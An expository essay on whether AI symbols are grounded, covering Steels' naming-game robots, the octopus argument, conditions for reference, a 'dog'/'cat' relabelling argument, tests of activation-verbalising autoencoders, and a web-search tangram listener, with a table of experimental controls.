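In *The symbol grounding problem has been solved, so what's next?*, Steels (2008) calls a symbol grounded if its user has a method, such as a classifier that works on camera data, for deciding which objects it applies to. By this definition, machines already had grounded symbols in the early 1970s, when a robot called Shakey could follow a command to go to the next room and approach the big pyramid in the corner. But Shakey's programmers had chosen its categories and attached the words to them. For Steels,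 the remaining question was whether machines could make these links themselves.

His answer came from a successor to the Talking Heads game, with much the same rules. Humanoid robots walked up to a table of colour samples and invented both their words and their colour categories as they played. They represented each category as a region around a typical colour.

Steels used success in the game as his test, and the robots came to succeed almost every time. He reasoned that robots without coordinated words and categories would win only by chance. He also reports that agents that practised telling colours apart without naming them learned to tell them apart, but their categories varied much more from one agent to another than those of agents that also named the colours.

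The test is convincing for this game, because the robots had little besides colour to communicate about. It is less convincing in general, since neural networks have won games about random noise, which contained no objects to name. The researchers also scripted each round, including the pointing and the rule for updating scores, but this doesn't undermine the claim because the script contained no words or colour categories.

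But the claim does not extend to today's multimodal models. Steels excluded systems that learn an existing language from labelled examples, because people choose the examples and supply the concepts. He believed this approach would never solve the grounding problem. Multimodal models learn mostly from text and captions that people wrote, so by his standard even a perfect score in a game played in English would not show that their words are grounded.

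That standard may be too strict. Children don't invent most of their words either, and Steels says that new agents who join a population tend to learn the words already in use. If a newcomer's words can be grounded, then inheriting a language doesn't rule grounding out. The question is then how the learner connects the words to things.

### Learning from text alone

In 2020, the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on linguistic form (text without the things it is about) cannot learn meaning. They define meaning as a relation between expressions and communicative intent, or what a speaker wants to convey.

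Coelho Mollo and Millière retell Bender and Koller's main example. Two English speakers, stranded on neighbouring islands, telegraph each other through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns the statistical patterns in the signals. It then cuts the cable and answers both people itself, although it doesn't know what a coconut is or that the signals stand for anything. Bender and Koller expected the octopus to fail if asked how to build a coconut catapult. Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that language models often reply plausibly to such questions, and in their version the castaways might never notice the switch.

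A referential game would reveal the octopus's lack of grounding more reliably. Suppose it hears "the dog on the water" and must choose among four new photographs. It has learned how the words go together but has never connected them to anything it has seen, so it can only guess and will win 25% of rounds on average. A multimodal model that wins 90% must have learned some connection between words and images. Bender and Koller's argument is about systems trained only on form, so it does not apply to this model.

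Their point about intent still applies. A listener can match "dog" to a photograph of a dog without working out why the speaker mentioned it, and in an easy game that match is enough to win. Games in which several candidates fit the words are more relevant here, because the listener has to consider what the speaker was trying to do.

Images may not be enough for reference either. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine an implant that records everything a person sees, hears and does throughout life, and a network trained on millions of these recordings to predict the next few seconds. The network would connect the word "football" with the sight of a pitch, the sound of a kick and the movement of a leg. But these are all recorded signals, and connecting them with each other would not explain why any of them is about football.

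### Three conditions for reference

Coelho Mollo and Millière look for that explanation in theories of how mental states come to be about things. They separate five uses of "grounding" and argue that the problem concerns referential grounding, the connection between a representation and the thing it represents. Simplifying their account, an internal state refers to something when three conditions hold:

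1. The state carries information about the thing through a causal connection, as smoke carries information about fire.
2. The system uses the state because it carries that information.
3. Evolution or learning has given the state the job of carrying the information, which makes error possible. Some cells in the brain's visual cortex have the job of detecting edges, so a cell that fires when there is no edge has made a mistake.

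A referential game can test the first two conditions. For the first, an experimenter changes the target and checks whether the speaker's message changes too. For the second, the experimenter keeps the pictures the same, changes the message, and checks whether the listener chooses a different picture.

No score can test the third condition, because it concerns how a listener learned. Two listeners could learn in different ways and still make the same choice in every round, and on this account the words might refer to things for only one of them.

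The neural networks of 2016 plausibly meet all three conditions, since training strengthened the symbols that had led to correct choices. But training gave each symbol the job of helping the listener find the target, and a symbol for "the redder one" could do that as well as a name for dogs. A network can therefore meet the conditions even when it is unclear what its symbols refer to.

It is harder to say whether large language models meet the third condition. Training on text rewards a model for predicting the next word, whether or not the text is true. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that some models do have the right history, particularly those fine-tuned on people's ratings of their answers. Ratings can connect a model's words to the world, because a rater who knows the facts can mark down a false answer. But raters also reward answers that only sound right, so the strength of this connection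 probably varies by subject.

Training on the game itself connects a model's words more directly to what they refer to. When Tang and colleagues trained a speaker on people's choices among three balls, a click on the wrong ball counted against the description. The game may therefore be more useful for grounding a model's words during training than for testing whether they are grounded.

Coelho Mollo and Millière also hold that a model doesn't need images for reference, and cite evidence that text alone conveys some of the world's structure. After seeing a few colour words matched with the numerical codes that computers use for colours, GPT-3, a text-only model from 2020, could produce suitable codes for other colour words. It could also learn direction words in a small world made of typed characters, even when the experimenters rotated that world. The rotated version suggests a limit to what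 text alone can do, because the model had apparently learned from text how the directions relate to one another but needed the examples to know which way "north" pointed.

*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) objects that it is unclear what referential grounding achieves if it isn't evidence that a model understands language. Coelho Mollo and Millière had deliberately left understanding aside, and they think grounding may be a step towards it but is probably not enough. Their position is consistent, but they mean less by "grounded" than many readers will assume.

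### Swapping "dog" and "cat"

Suppose two players use English and win every round of a game with four candidates: a dog, a cat, a bicycle and a bowl of oranges. Both players then swap the words "dog" and "cat". The speaker now says "cat" for the dog, and the listener chooses the dog when it hears "cat".

| Target | Message | The partner chooses | An English speaker chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | "cat" | Dog | Cat |
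| Cat | "dog" | Cat | Dog |
| Bicycle | "bicycle" | Bicycle | Bicycle |
| Oranges | "oranges" | Oranges | Oranges |

The pair still wins 100% of rounds. If each picture is the target equally often, an English speaker who reads the same messages wins only 50%, while random guessing wins 25%.

The argument works for any relabelling that the listener can reverse. Let $s(C, t)$ be the speaker's message for target $t$ among candidates $C$, let $r(C, m)$ be the listener's choice after message $m$, and let $\sigma$ be a rule that replaces each message with a different one. If the speaker applies $\sigma$ and the listener undoes it, the choice is

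$$r\big(C,\ \sigma^{-1}(\sigma(s(C,t)))\big) = r\big(C,\ s(C,t)\big),$$

which is the same as before in every round. With only ten words there are 3,628,800 ways to assign them to ten meanings. All of these codes score the same, and only one is English.

Success in the game can show that a code carries information, but it cannot show on its own that the words have their public meaning. If two players swap "cat" and "dog", their words are still grounded, since "cat" reliably picks out dogs for them, but they can still mislead everyone else.

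The argument concerns what a score can prove and doesn't show that such swaps are likely. If a speaker learned English and was then frozen, playing the game wouldn't lead it to swap "dog" and "cat". The risk is greater when both players learn together, as in the translation game, where the speaker came to use "punk" for children.

### Putting another network's activations into words

In October 2026, Denamganaï applied the relabelling argument to a tool for inspecting language models. As a model processes a conversation, it produces activations, long lists of numbers that hold intermediate results. A natural language autoencoder tries to put an activation into English. One network, the verbaliser, reads the activation $h$ and writes a short explanation $z$. Another, the reconstructor, turns the explanation back into a list of numbers $\hat{h}(z)$. The pair trains to minimise

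$$1 - \cos\big(\hat{h}(z),\, h\big),$$

which is zero when the two lists point in the same direction.

This is a generative game with the activation as the target. But people want the explanations so that they can check claims about what the model was doing. That is a discriminative game, in which a reader has to tell a true account from false ones. Denamganaï proves that relabelling never changes a reconstruction score, although it can change what a reader concludes. Even a high reconstruction score therefore cannot guarantee that the explanations inform a reader.

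An experiment by Zhang and Turner, which Denamganaï cites, shows how little the reconstruction score can reveal in practice. They started training one autoencoder with implausible explanations. After training, its reconstructions accounted for 68% of the variation in activations, compared with 70% for the standard version. But a model judge found only 0.7% of its claims plausible, compared with 7.6% for the standard version's.

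Denamganaï then tested the explanations directly, using 96 conversations with Qwen2.5-7B and 93 with Gemma-3-12B. A language model wrote a short true account of one aspect of each conversation, such as its topic. It then wrote up to eight altered versions by changing one or two claims, for example turning a "reality-shifting" adventure into a "time-traveling" one. A reader's score $A$ is the share of altered versions it ranks below the true account, counting ties as half, so chance is 50%.

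Sometimes the candidates themselves give the answer away, perhaps because all the rivals contain the same odd phrase. To measure this, Denamganaï gave each reader the evidence from a different conversation while keeping the candidates the same. The resulting score is the floor, $A_{\text{floor}}$, and the gain is

$$\text{gain} = \frac{A - A_{\text{floor}}}{1 - A_{\text{floor}}}.$$

This has the same form as the correction for chance in an ordinary game, with the measured floor in place of $1/N$. A gain of 0% means the evidence didn't help, and a gain of 100% means it led to a perfect ranking. The table shows the results for Qwen with another language model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, as the judge.

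| What the judge read | Wording of the true account | Floor | Score | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | Original | 56.3% | 61.5% | 12.0% |
| Explanation | Paraphrased | 53.3% | 59.1% | 12.5% |
| Transcript | Original | 60.3% | 99.9% | 99.7% |
| Transcript | Paraphrased | 57.5% | 96.5% | 91.8% |

The explanation did little to help the judge against close rivals, while with the transcript the judge could settle nearly every case. The transcript had a built-in advantage, because Denamganaï kept only rivals that another judge had rejected after reading it, but the difference is still very large. With Gemma's explanations, the judge gained about 25%.

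The same explanations did much better when the rivals were true accounts of other conversations, with gains for Qwen between 58% and 74%, except for one small model that could hardly use the explanations. A rough summary of the subject is enough to tell a conversation about trademarks from one about cooking, but not to tell whether the user asked about trademarks or copyright.

A private code between verbaliser and reconstructor could have caused this failure, so Denamganaï tested the explanations on reconstructors from outside the pair. When Gemma's reconstructor was given Qwen's explanations, its gain against close rivals was within 0.3 percentage points of the gain for Qwen's own reconstructor, so a private code doesn't explain Qwen's result. On Gemma's explanations, Gemma's own reconstructor beat Qwen's by 12 points with the original wording, but Qwen's did better when the true account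 was a paraphrase.

Denamganaï favours the explanation that nothing in the training rewards a verbaliser for ruling out a close alternative. The results are consistent with this, but Denamganaï leaves the proof to later work. One test would be to train a verbaliser against close alternatives and see whether the gain rises.

Checking a conversation against its transcript is also the easy case, since anyone with the transcript can do it without the tool. The question in a second experiment was whether a hint in the prompt had caused the model's answer to a multiple-choice question, which Denamganaï determined by running the model again without the hint. A simple classifier could partly recover this from Qwen's activations, scoring 73% on one set of questions and 72% on another (chance 50%), so the target contained some of the information. But none of the speaker's 465 explanations mentioned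 a hint, and readers of the explanations gained at most 8%.

### A listener that searches the web

A listener can also win without having learned to see in the way that researchers usually assume. *TRACE*, from September 2026, tests a listener with no learned visual features in the step where it compares images. It uses messages from the online tangram games of Hawkins and colleagues, with 12 candidates and a chance level of 8.3%. For each message, the program takes four steps:

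1. It keeps the nouns, verbs and conjunctions, and adds the words "tangram figure".
2. It enters the result in a commercial image search and downloads the first seven pictures.
3. It aligns each picture with each of the 12 tangrams by matching distinctive points, a technique from before the era of deep learning.
4. It measures how similar the aligned images are and chooses the tangram with the best match.

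The program found 44.3% of the targets. SigLIP-large, the best of six networks trained to match images with text, found 43.0%, and the other five found between 12.7% and 33.3%. People found 77–80% in the original games. The paper reports 991 trials for this comparison, but its uncertainty range for the program, 37% to 52%, is what you would expect from about 170 trials. With a range that wide, either the program or SigLIP-large could be several points better than the other.

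The program did depend on the words. When it received pictures retrieved for a different message, its score fell to 6.1%. The author also inspected the downloaded pictures and found none of the target tangrams.

This is a reason not to read too much into a score of about 40% on tangrams, but the program still relied on a link between words and the world. Most of that link was outside the listener, in a search engine that had learned from human-made material to match phrases like "ice skater" with pictures. *TRACE* acknowledges that this makes the comparison unequal.

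The result also does not extend to the best current models. In Wang and Rambow's 2026 tests, which used fuller human descriptions, Gemini 3.1 Pro came within six percentage points of people on tangrams, a performance that a simple program scoring 44% cannot explain.

### Controls for a valid test

Each way in which a score can mislead calls for a different control.

| Possible problem | Control | Kind of grounding it bears on |
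|---|---|---|
| Two copies of a model share a quirk or a private code | Give the same messages to a different listener | Symbol grounding, and conversational grounding in repeated games |
| The model remembers the images and their captions | Use new images | Symbol grounding |
| The distractors are too easy | Use distractors that differ from the target in one detail | Symbol grounding |
| The candidates give the answer away | Swap messages between rounds to find the floor | Symbol grounding |
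| The message contains a label or position | Search the messages, and replace the pictures with blanks | Both |
| A much simpler system scores as well | Report that system's score too | Symbol grounding |
| The partners' replies make no difference | Replace them with replies from another game | Conversational grounding |

Changing the listener is the most direct answer to the relabelling argument, because an outsider doesn't know about the swap. If the score falls, though, the new listener may simply be worse at the game. Crossing two pairs helps to separate these explanations. Let $a_{AB}$ be the accuracy of speaker A with listener B. The advantage of playing with one's own partner is then

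$$\frac{a_{AA} + a_{BB}}{2} - \frac{a_{AB} + a_{BA}}{2}.$$

If the original pairs win 95% and 85% of rounds and the crossed pairs win 75% and 65%, the averages are 90% and 70%, so the original pairs have a 20-point advantage. A generally weak listener lowers both averages equally, so it doesn't affect the difference. Two models that learned from similar data may still share quirks, so people are better listeners for testing whether words have their ordinary meaning.

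New images matter because a model's training data may include a famous test picture and its description. *TRACE* compares CLIP's scores on well-known tangrams with its scores on random groups of 12 from KiloGram, a collection of 1,013 shapes. The smaller version of CLIP identified 17.8% of the well-known tangrams and 20.6% of the KiloGram shapes, and the larger version identified 26.2% and 25.3%. CLIP came out in 2021 and KiloGram in 2022, so CLIP is unlikely to have learned KiloGram's descriptions. Because its scores on the two sets were similar, its scores on the well-known tangrams don't appear to come from memory.

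A test with close distractors also needs the floor, because an experimenter who creates distractors by editing a true description may leave signs of the editing. Denamganaï's floors ranged from 32% to 70% instead of staying at 50%. When the candidates are texts, paraphrasing is a further check. Qwen's own reconstructor gained 17.8% from the explanations when the true account had its original wording but only 2.0% after a paraphrase, which suggests that it was mostly responding to the wording.

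A speaker can leak the answer by writing "image B" when both players see the same labels. Shuffling the images separately for each player removes some leaks, and searching the messages can reveal others. When the images are blank, the listener's accuracy should fall to $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of candidate images. If it doesn't, something other than the match between words and images is helping the listener.

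A model could pass all the checks for symbol grounding and still be poor at conversational grounding, since most of those checks need only one message and one guess. Steels cites laboratory work by Bruno Galantucci in which people had to establish a new way of communicating, and the main skill was noticing and repairing misunderstandings. An experimenter could test this by planting a misunderstanding, such as having one partner confirm the wrong picture, to see whether the other notices. Substituting replies from another game tests whether players use what their partner tells them. Pseudo-dyads show how much two players' words would overlap without a shared history.

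In a repeated game, a fall in the score after a change of listener is harder to interpret. The original partners may have been using a private code, or they may have agreed during the game on descriptions that a stranger doesn't know, as people do with "the ice skater". The earlier messages can help distinguish the two. If the partners began in ordinary English, a newcomer should understand their first descriptions about as well as the original listener did. The newcomer should have trouble only with the later, shorter ones, and should recover after reading the earlier rounds. If the partners used a private code from the start, the newcomer would have trouble even with the first round.
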